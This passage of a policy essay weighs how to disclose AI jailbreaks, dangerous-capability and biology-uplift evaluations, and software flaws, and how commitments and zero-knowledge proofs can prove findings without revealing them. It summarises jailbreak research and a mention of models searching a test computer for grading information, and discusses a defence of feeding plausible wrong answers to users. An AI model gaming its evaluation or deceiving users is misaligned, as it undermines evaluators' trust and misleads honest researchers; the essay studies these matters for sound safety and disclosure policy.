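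Anthropic faced the same problem in 2024, when its researchers found a jailbreak that worked on its own models and on competitors'. According to its post *Many-shot jailbreaking*, the company briefed other developers confidentially, added defences to its own service and then published the method. It published because it expected others to discover the jailbreak soon if they hadn't already, wanted more people to work on a remedy, and judged that the models of the time did not pose truly catastrophic risks. That last reason has weakened. Since then, Anthropic has put special filters on its stronger models because it could not rule out that they would help someone make a weapon.

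In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes most of the large American developers, agreed to share vulnerability information with one another. An outside researcher still has to contact each company separately, and the agreement does not cover the many smaller firms that build products on these models.

Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, even those the flaw affects, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that nobody leaks is 94% with six recipients but only 37% with a hundred.

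### What counts as a fix

A developer must first confirm that the jailbreak works. This is harder than checking a forged signature, because a model's answers to the same request may vary, and the developer may have updated the model since the finder tested it. The developer can then block the reported wording, retrain a filter or retrain the model. Blocking the wording is quickest, but close variants still work.

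Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues ran into this limit in 2023, when they found an input that made ChatGPT print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. They pointed out that patching an exploit is often much easier than fixing the vulnerability behind it. OpenAI could filter out the input they had used, but the model would still have memorised the data. Similarly, when Anthropic tried to fix its 2024 jailbreak, training the model to resist only delayed the attack, while screening and altering requests reduced the success rate in one case from 61% to 2%.

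Cutting a jailbreak's success rate to 2% is enough to stop a casual user but not someone who can try a hundred times. The developer could ask the finder to attack the repaired system for a few more days, and call the jailbreak fixed only if variations of it no longer work.

A company that runs its own model can repair it centrally, so an embargo of a few days may give it enough time to block a particular method. If the model needs retraining, 90 days may be too short. A single deadline for all jailbreaks would therefore be hard to justify, but the finder should still set a date, for the same reason Project Zero does.

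Project Zero's rule about declined reports is also a poor fit for jailbreaks. The bounty programme that Google launched for its AI products in October 2025 excludes them, as did OpenAI's first programme in 2023. Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the product instead, because it thinks solving them takes long-term work that doesn't suit individual rewards. Under the rule, a researcher could treat the exclusion as a refusal to fix the flaw and publish immediately, even though a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon is just as harmful when the company doesn't pay for reports of it.

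Developers of an open-weight model can only fix a jailbreak in the next release. Publishing the jailbreak gives the model's users little extra power, since they can strip out the safeguards anyway. Zou and colleagues' result points to a more serious danger, that attackers can develop jailbreaks in private on an open model and then use them on closed ones. Anyone who finds a jailbreak on an open model should therefore test it on closed models too, and tell their developers if it works. Those developers could even retire a model they can't protect, much as browser makers retired SHA-1.

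### Flaw reports, bounties and protection for testers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a reporting system that the AI field lacks. Researchers would file a standard report that records the model version, how to reproduce the flaw, how often it occurs and whom it might affect. Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover much more than traditional security bugs, and would promise not to punish testers who follow agreed rules. A shared centre would then pass each report to all the developers and other firms that need it, so researchers would not have to guess whom to tell. The centre would have to decide whom to trust with a jailbreak that works on many models, and keep the list short enough to prevent leaks.

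Testers need the promise because companies' terms of service often forbid bypassing safeguards. A company may close a tester's account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), an earlier paper by Longpre and others, asked companies to commit to doing neither in response to good-faith research. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

The law protects testers only in part. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking statute. But the policy was written for security flaws, so a test for biased or dangerous answers may fall outside it, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on circumventing digital locks, partly because it thought the obstacles researchers described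 came from companies' terms of service. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a template for a promise companies can make to protect AI testers. Adopting it is voluntary, so testers' protection still depends largely on the company whose model they are testing.

Some companies pay for jailbreaks through special programmes. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. Participants needed approval and had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the answers and their findings. Keeping such prompts secret is sensible, but an agreement that covers all findings also prevents the winner from warning other developers whose models have the same weakness, or from telling the public that a repair has failed. A company could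 keep the prompts confidential while letting the finder notify named competitors and publish a summary after a fixed date.

### The PHP2Shell leak

Two episodes in 2026 strained the usual process for reporting software flaws, and a similar process for jailbreaks would face the same pressures. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

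The maintainers had known about one of the flaws since 2024, but at that time nobody had found a practical way to exploit it, and each proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the small security team spent months unable to agree. Then researchers using AI showed that attackers could exploit the flaw. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), the security company Calif reported a flaw on 11 August 2026, another company, Wiz, followed on 24 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on 18 September. Three reports in 38 days is far more than the rediscovery rates in the 2017 studies would predict, though a single famous case can't establish a new rate.

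On 16 October one of the researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. According to Chainguard's chief executive, the company used a leading AI model and a basic prompt to find the same problem that night (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). Moussouris concludes that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands".

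Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would name the vendor and product within about a week of reporting each flaw, so that companies further down the supply chain could prepare. The team had argued that this doesn't help attackers, because all complex software has flaws. That argument was reasonable when searching a product for flaws took a specialist months. It is less convincing if an attacker with a model can search the named product in one evening, but Project Zero kept the practice in its new policy.

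The identifiers of the two flaws leaked on 20 October, and the maintainers brought the release forward from the 22nd to the 21st. That evening Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. The next morning, more than six hours before the agreed time, Chainguard released fixed versions, from which others could work out the flaws. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other companies had confirmed attacks. A board member of the PHP Foundation replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a successful exploit. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. Barnes sided with the Foundation because someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first attempt would never last.

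Close to 100 vendors were taking part in the embargo by then, but it still kept most of the technical details private for 71 days. Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky organised a similar effort to repair a flaw in the internet's address system, and the details leaked 13 days after the patches came out. The trouble with PHP2Shell began before users had any patch to install.

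### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

Since April 2026, Anthropic has used its Mythos model to search open-source software for flaws as part of Project Glasswing. It lists the results in a public ledger, which on 2 November contained 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called this a staggering failure and noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

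The comparison by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the numbers against Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects. Maintainers had released patches for 629 of those findings, including many that the ledger did not yet mark as fixed. That is about one in eight, which is still low. Anthropic attributes the backlog of unreported findings to the time people need to check each one.

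The maintainers who receive the reports then check them again. Maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge number of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources, in effect returning to full disclosure for those flaws.

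Anthropic's shorter deadlines will add to the pressure. The company already has reports of serious flaws that are past its 90-day limit, and it has given the maintainers another 30 days before it publishes them. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws went unfixed through a deadline three times as long as the new one. A deadline works well on a company that has been putting off a repair, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to make one. Anthropic says it will supply a patch where possible and agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending a large batch of reports.

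Automated attacks can produce a huge number of variations of a jailbreak. An AI company that receives each one as a separate report will soon have a backlog like curl's, even though it has far more staff. Finders would help more by grouping variations that exploit the same weakness into one report.

### Whether to publish a jailbreak at all

The usual argument for publishing is that the weakness exists whether or not anyone writes about it. Hall and colleagues make this point about security flaws in general, and people already trade jailbreaks on public forums. If researchers keep quiet, a hospital that builds a service on a chatbot may believe the developer's claims about its safeguards while attackers know those claims are wrong. This is a strong reason to publish that a safeguard failed, how often and on which models, but a much weaker reason to publish the working prompt, which the hospital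 seldom needs. Researchers also cannot assume that attackers already have every jailbreak, since some of the best-protected systems have withstood thousands of hours of organised attempts.

Other researchers sometimes need the details, because they can't test a defence against an attack they have never seen. But many jailbreak papers contribute little beyond another way past safeguards already known to be weak, as Javier Rando complains in *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper* (2025). He would prefer work that uncovers new kinds of vulnerability. Hall and colleagues note a similar standard in computer security, where a good attack paper is expected to offer an insight or a remedy as well as the attack. A jailbreak paper can often meet this standard by explaining why a whole type of safeguard fails, using harmless requests as examples.

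The main argument against publishing a jailbreak is that it is so easy to use. Project Zero defends releasing details of unfixed software flaws by arguing that turning a report into a reliable attack takes considerable extra work, and that anyone able to do it could find other flaws. Neither point holds for a prompt that a reader can copy. Supporters of publication can answer that software reports are also becoming easier to turn into attacks, and that Project Zero has responded by shortening its deadlines instead of withholding its reports. Shorter deadlines make sense for a jailbreak that the developer can block in a few days. If nobody can block it, anyone who reads the published prompt can use it for as long as the model stays in use.

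What the finder should publish, and when, depends on what the jailbreak makes the model do. If it gets a chatbot to swear or write a rude poem, the finder can publish everything after a short notice, because the developer will suffer mainly embarrassment. If it reliably gets detailed help with a biological weapon, the finder should keep the prompt private until the affected models are repaired or withdrawn, which for open weights may mean indefinitely. The finder can still set a date for announcing that the safeguard failed, and the developer should not be able to postpone that date by leaving the flaw unfixed.

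## Publishing dangerous-capability evaluations and uplift studies

A jailbreak is a fault in a safeguard, so whoever finds one can tell the developer and wait for a repair before publishing. A dangerous-capability evaluation may find no fault. If a model answers practical virology questions better than virologists do, it is working as its developer intended, and the same answers help people who make vaccines. No one can patch that, so evaluators can't use a repair date to decide when to publish.

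An evaluation report also helps attackers in a different way from a published attack on a cipher, which shows how to defeat that cipher. The report may show which model performs best on a subject, which step of a dangerous project most beginners fail at, and whether a model can get them past it. Officials need much the same information to put obstacles in the right places.

### Bostrom's types of information hazard

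In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified dangerous information partly by its form. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, and sometimes showing that something can be done is enough.

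Evaluators have most reason to worry about attention hazards, which arise when someone points to an especially potent idea, even one already in print. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm to find one that will work, and defenders who publish a careful list of their worst weaknesses shorten that search. An evaluator therefore can't show that a report is safe to publish just by saying that everything in it was already on the internet.

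Bostrom also describes template hazards, in which people copy an example such as a bad role model, and signaling hazards, in which an action reveals something about the person who takes it. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. An AI company might similarly avoid testing for a danger because a bad result would make it look reckless.

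Suppression can backfire too, because an adversary who notices it will infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He catalogued the ways knowledge does harm but did not weigh them against its benefits. An evaluator can use his categories of harm to decide what to look for in a report, but not whether to publish it.

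### The parts of an evaluation report

An evaluator seldom has to publish or withhold a report as a whole, because its parts carry different hazards and help different people.

| Part | Main hazard | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Idea, attention | A warning, or some reassurance | Whether a model is worth trying |
| Scores of named models | Attention | A comparison of developers | Which model to use |
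| Method | Usually slight | A chance to find mistakes and repeat the test | Little |
| Questions and answers | Data | A chance to correct the answers | Solutions to practical problems |
| Transcripts | Data, template | A view of how people get help | Prompts and habits to copy |
| Analysis of failures | Attention | Where an obstacle would do most good | Which step to get help with |

The headline finding is less hazardous to publish than it was, because AI companies have been giving the same warning themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that several companies said in 2025 that their models posed new risks of enabling biological threats. Publishing a named model's scores is a bigger problem when its weights are open, because the developer can't respond to a worrying result by adding filters.

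A second reason for evaluators to withhold test questions is that published questions end up in later models' training data. A high score may then mean only that a model has seen the answers.

Transcripts and analyses of failure are the hardest parts to decide about, because attackers and defenders would both learn a lot from them. They belong in Swire's information sharing category.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

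Researchers at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. It asks about practical problems in virology laboratories but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones, so random guessing would succeed at most one time in 16.

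Expert virologists answered about 22% of the questions correctly, with 15 to 30 minutes for each and access to anything except language models and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in the original study outscored 94% of the experts, even on questions in their own specialities.

SecureBio lets developers run the test but does not publish the questions. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether experts scored 22% because the questions are hard or because some of the official answers are debatable. Virologists reviewed the questions, which makes widespread errors unlikely, but readers have to take that on trust. Readers also need to know which version of the test a developer used. When the American company Reflection AI tested its model in 2026, it used a new release of the VCT and left out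 172 of the 279 questions because they require images.

Publishing the VCT result was useful because it led two groups to try to measure how much AI models help novices. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains that nobody knew whether a model that could beat virologists on a test could help a novice do real laboratory work.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, who mostly worked at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest set. They worked either with access to several leading models or with only the internet. The ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between the two conditions, and the 47 with technical backgrounds each worked in only one.

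Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the VCT, it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' score. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Access made no clear difference on one set of problems for which both groups received a published paper containing the key method. The researchers suspect that models help most with finding the right literature, which the paper made unnecessary. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task.

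Because the paper describes its methods in detail, readers can correct two of its headline claims. It says that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, and the share of right answers rose only by a factor of about 3.4. The abstract also says that 89.6% of the people who used models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. According to the body of the paper, they gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker finding because some may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

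Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper creates an attention hazard, since it tells people with little training that a model can supply the expertise they lack. They published it so that governments and developers could respond, but left out operational details. That was a reasonable compromise, given how much companies had already said in public.

They also found that plausible wrong answers often deterred determined users better than refusals, because a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere. A developer who adopted this defence would be relying on security by obscurity. The defence would work less well now that anyone can read about it and check one model's answers against another's, and it would also mislead honest researchers.

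### Novices in a laboratory

Solving problems on a screen doesn't show that someone can do the physical work. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit, ran the largest public trial of whether language models help novices do that work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, gave them safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

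The participants worked without help from staff for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus but do not form a complete procedure. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Staff who assessed the work did not know which group had produced it.

Only four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of that group also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement in success, with a plausible range from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

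The trial found that models made no significant difference. This is fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Publishing Active Site's result still corrected a common belief. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 47 specialists and 30 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. If Active Site had kept the result private, governments and companies would have kept relying on expectations that were much too high. Attackers learned that the models of 2025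 would probably not have helped them much, so publication may have discouraged some of them.

Before Active Site published its study, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and gave permission. The researchers published the study's preregistration, statistical plan and analysis code, but their data availability statement doesn't list the participants' conversations with the models. They also disclosed changes to the study, such as lowering the standard for success in one task after the trial ended but before they knew which participants were in which group.

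*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on a new analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the novices' conversations with the models. The models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that held the novices back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

This finding makes the 2025 result less reassuring, because part of the obstacle was a weakness that developers are steadily removing. Governments need to know that, but an attacker could also infer from it that newer models are worth another try. A complete list of the models' mistakes with corrections would help the attacker far more, and researchers can make the general point without publishing one.

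The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the laboratory and computer studies and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two studies used different tasks, people and measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### What company reports include and leave out

Companies run many of these tests themselves. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which 527 novices planned hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased model and others used only the internet. One group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had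 contributed to.

The researchers decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. The developer then trained the model to handle such requests more safely and updated its filters, and in a second test the model no longer exceeded the threshold. This was close to coordinated disclosure, since the developer made the repair before publication.

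Gupta and colleagues withheld the plans and the model's name. Without the name, customers can't tell whether they are using that model, and outsiders can't repeat the second test. But the paper shows which stages of planning the model helped with most, and this is an attention hazard. The developer has fixed its model, but other models may give similar help.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accompanied the release of Beam, an open-weight model. Before the release, the company gave ten novices access to Beam and ten access to a rival open model, and asked them to spend five hours planning how to recreate a historical pandemic virus. An expert scored each plan on 14 points. The specialists who wrote the scoring guide left out several key points so that the guide would not be an information hazard. Leaving them out was sensible, but it made the measurement less accurate,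 because a plan could score well and still lack something essential.

Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using the rival model. One person in the rival model's group scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. The company concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but 20 people are too few to support that. If a model helped one novice in ten write a good plan, a group of ten would include no such person about 35% of the time. A safety team should also worry more about the person who scored 56 than about the average. Readers can make this objection because the company published every participant's score. The median was zero in both groups, so reporting only medians would have hidden the high score.

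The same report names 13 open-weight models and gives their scores on tests of virology and dangerous pathogens, and how often each refuses high-risk requests. Regulators may want this list, but someone choosing a model to misuse would want it too. Reflection AI could have replaced its rivals' names with letters and sent the names to governments and the developers concerned, and readers would still have seen how Beam compared with the other models.

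OpenAI took a different approach to some of the tests in its system card for GPT-6.2, the report it published with the model. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a description of a test in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet published. The model can't have memorised them, which makes the test fairer, but outsiders can't repeat it. Another test asked the model to plan changes to harmless stand-in organisms in a simulation, which is much safer to describe than the same task with dangerous organisms.

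### What secrecy costs

If a company publishes only its conclusion, nobody else can check it. That matters because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to play down the danger, while one that wants to impress investors or justify restricting access has a reason to exaggerate it.

Flawed tests also go uncorrected for longer when they are kept private. In several of Reflection AI's tests, the instructions showed the answer format with a dollar sign before a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring software treated their answers as missing. The company noticed and corrected the scores. Otherwise, it would have underestimated what those models knew, and readers who saw only the final numbers could not have found the error.

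Some models also searched the test computer for information about how the company would grade them. They found nothing useful, but if they had found an answer, a less careful evaluator might have mistaken it for the model's own knowledge. Reports often leave out the details readers need to judge such problems. According to Gupta and colleagues, the 2025 paper STREAM, which sets a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, found that no developer's report met all its criteria.

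A developer can also choose the comparison that suits it. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as limited partly because similar open models already existed. If every developer compares its model only with earlier ones, capabilities could rise a long way without any single release appearing to increase the risk. Active Site and Amazon compared people using models with people who had only the internet. That comparison shows a model's whole effect, and a developer could report it alongside the comparison with existing models.

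Withholding details may also protect less than it used to. The UK's AI Security Institute has begun testing whether AI coding agents can rebuild specialised biological tools whose developers released only partial information (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). If they can, a developer who publishes a paper but withholds the code has hidden less than he thinks. Evaluators could run the same kind of test on a redacted report before releasing it.

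### Checking by vetted reviewers

People who favour secrecy can reply that the public doesn't need to see everything as long as a few trusted specialists do. Such limited sharing can work well. SecureBio and RAND corrected an important misreading of the Active Site trial by studying conversations that were not available for download with the original paper. AISI shares its findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, who can act on details that would be risky to publish.

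One limit is the small number of reviewers. SecureBio helped write the VCT and the computer study, supplied other tests that Reflection AI used, reanalysed the Active Site trial and worked with the AI Security Institute on its test of coding agents. The VCT's lead author also sat on the committee that decided which Active Site participants had followed the rules closely enough to count in a secondary analysis. This overlap is not improper, since few people have the necessary expertise. But reviewers who work together may all miss the same thing, as can happen among cryptographers.

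Reviewers may also depend on the people they are supposed to check. The Active Site trial tested models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised its publication. A board with that power could also block an embarrassing result. Hong and colleagues reduced this danger by registering the study before it began, so people would have noticed if no result had followed.

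Even a fully independent reviewer can usually tell the public only that a claim seems right. People who distrust the reviewer cannot check the evidence themselves, although graded access and cryptographic proofs can partly solve this problem.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover what the largest developers must disclose.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | What developers publish | What they may withhold |
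|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Material that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Probably much the same, as the text follows California's |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in support of binding duties under the EU's AI Act | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Material that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

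California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, 2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can meet these obligations. The bill's text, published by the California Legislature, also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

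A developer that redacts something under SB 53 must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, and an investigator can later find out what it was. But the law doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or require anyone to publish individual scores, test questions or transcripts. An analysis for the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that transparency alone is not enough.

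The threshold also leaves out some models whose scores could interest an attacker. By the usual rule of thumb, Beam's initial training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a small fraction of California's threshold, so its developer probably had no duty under SB 53 to publish the model's biological evaluations.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments copied California's requirements for safety frameworks and added a similar report on each new model. New York also gave its financial regulator broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the regulator might eventually ask for more detail. Both state laws face some federal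 opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine reported at the time.

The European Commission received the final Code of Practice in July 2025. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risk, redacted only where national security law requires it, and publish a summary. This builds vetted review into the rules, because officials can compare the summary with the full report. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the underlying duties from August 2026. Signing is optional, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

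### Why cyber results are easier to publish

Someone who tests a model's hacking skills on real software may find a real flaw. They can report it, wait for the patch and then publish the test, the transcript and an account of where the model went wrong. Even a score alone helps defenders choose which model to run on their own systems.

Evaluators of biological capability can't test a plan by carrying it out, so Gupta and colleagues relied on experts' estimates of how likely each plan was to succeed, and Active Site used harmless stand-ins. Their results are therefore less certain than those of a hacking test in which a program either breaks in or doesn't. They are also less useful to defenders, because a hospital can't use a model that is good at virology to find and repair weaknesses in its patients, as a software company can with its code.

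The contrast is only partial. Patching one program doesn't remove a model's skill at finding flaws in others, and a ranking of models by hacking ability helps criminals as well as defenders. Some biological defences are also software. Companies that make DNA to order use programs to screen for dangerous sequences, and Reflection AI tested whether models could get past screening of that kind. An evaluator who finds a gap in the screening can report it to someone who can fix it, and should do so before publishing anything about how the model succeeded.

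Details of biological capability can also stay dangerous for longer than details of software attacks. Once most people have installed a patch, a transcript of an attack on the old program is mainly useful for teaching. An explanation of which laboratory step beginners fail at, and how to get past it, could still help an attacker in 20 years. Evaluators of biological capability should therefore publish the headline result, the method and the spread of scores promptly, and repeat their tests as models improve. They should share the step-by-step analysis of failures only with people who can use it to build safeguards, and it may never be safe to publish.

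## Showing that a finding is real without publishing it

An evaluator who withholds the dangerous part of a finding asks readers to take it on trust. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on the similar problem of how to convince someone of a fact without revealing the secret behind it, and their tools include commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. Researchers can also show a finding to a few outside reviewers, or deposit the sensitive data with an organisation that lets vetted applicants see it.

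### Commitments

A commitment is a published value that fixes a statement now without revealing it, so that others can check it later. It works like a sealed envelope on a public noticeboard. The researcher picks a random value r, combines it with the statement m and publishes

c = H(r, m),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-3, which turns a file into a short fingerprint as SHA-1 does but has no known practical weakness. To open the commitment, he publishes r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

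A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything useful about m from c. It is binding if the researcher can't later open c as a different statement. To cheat, he would need two different pairs of r and m with the same hash, which is a collision like the one that broke SHA-1. With a 224-bit version of SHA-3, finding one by brute force would take about 2¹¹² attempts.

The researcher also has to fix the length of r in advance. Otherwise, if he joins r and m before hashing them, he could choose an r that ends in "un" and open the same commitment as "safe", or move the boundary two letters to the left and open it as "unsafe".

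Some people publish H(m) alone, without r, which is risky if m is short. Suppose an evaluator has tested 77 novices and publishes the hash of a sentence giving the number who succeeded. There are only 78 possible numbers, so anyone who guesses the wording can hash all 78 sentences in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. If the evaluator includes an r of 256 random bits, the guesser must also find r among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

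Anthropic published hashes of this simpler kind in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore published SHA-3 hashes of 15 documents that described or demonstrated unpatched flaws, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. Their appendix describes each value as the hash of a document and mentions no random value.

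That probably did little harm, because nobody could guess every character of a long report or a working exploit. But anyone who obtains a leaked copy can confirm that it is genuine, whereas if Anthropic had used an r, they would need that too. The appendix also explains the security slightly wrongly, because it relies on the difficulty of working backwards from a hash to a document. Binding also requires that it be hard to find two documents with the same hash, since the person making the commitment chooses both. SHA-3 has both properties, so the commitments still bind Anthropic.

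The labels next to the hashes revealed more than the hashes did. Readers could learn from them, for example, that Anthropic had a way past a smartphone's lock screen and had found flaws in cryptography libraries. A skilled reader can sometimes find a flaw from hints like these, as the PHP leak later showed.

Anthropic is more careful in its later ledger. According to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the company lists only a hash and a date until it has told the maintainer about a finding. It then adds the finding's status and severity, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the embargo ends. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries for findings that the company had reported or planned to report.

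A commitment shows that its author had a particular document by a particular time, but not that the document is true or even has anything in it. Carlini and colleagues say that the files behind their hashes could be empty. Readers can't learn whether the claims are sound until the author opens the commitments.

An author can also cheat by making many commitments and opening only the flattering ones. A forecaster could commit to both "this model will pass the test" and "this model will fail it", then open whichever turned out right. To prevent this, the author has to list every commitment publicly and account for each one. Anthropic's ledger does this fairly well, because a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date and is marked as withdrawn.

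The dates are a weaker part of the ledger. Anthropic takes them from its own records and says that a date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A hash is evidence only from the moment other people can see it, so readers have to trust the company for any earlier date.

Someone who finds a jailbreak could commit to it cryptographically before contacting the developer. If the developer later said that it already knew about the method, or that the finder had reported something milder, the finder could open the commitment to show what he had found. He would need to include the random value r in the commitment, since a jailbreak prompt may be only a sentence long and someone could otherwise confirm a guess at it.

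### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment, because it convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Bob holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again, and Alice says whether he swapped them.

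If the balls were the same colour, Alice could only guess, and she would be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Bob can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

Modern zero-knowledge proofs don't need a back-and-forth between the prover and the checker, and they can show that a whole computer program ran correctly. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that reads two secret numbers and publishes their sum. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 can prove that it ran correctly and that the result was 5. Anyone can check the proof but can't tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

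To apply this to a security flaw, a researcher would write a program that tests an attack, then use the attack as the program's secret input. The proof would show that the researcher has an attack that passes the test. Researchers had tried this before 2026, mostly on flaws that somebody had already reported.

### Google's hidden circuits

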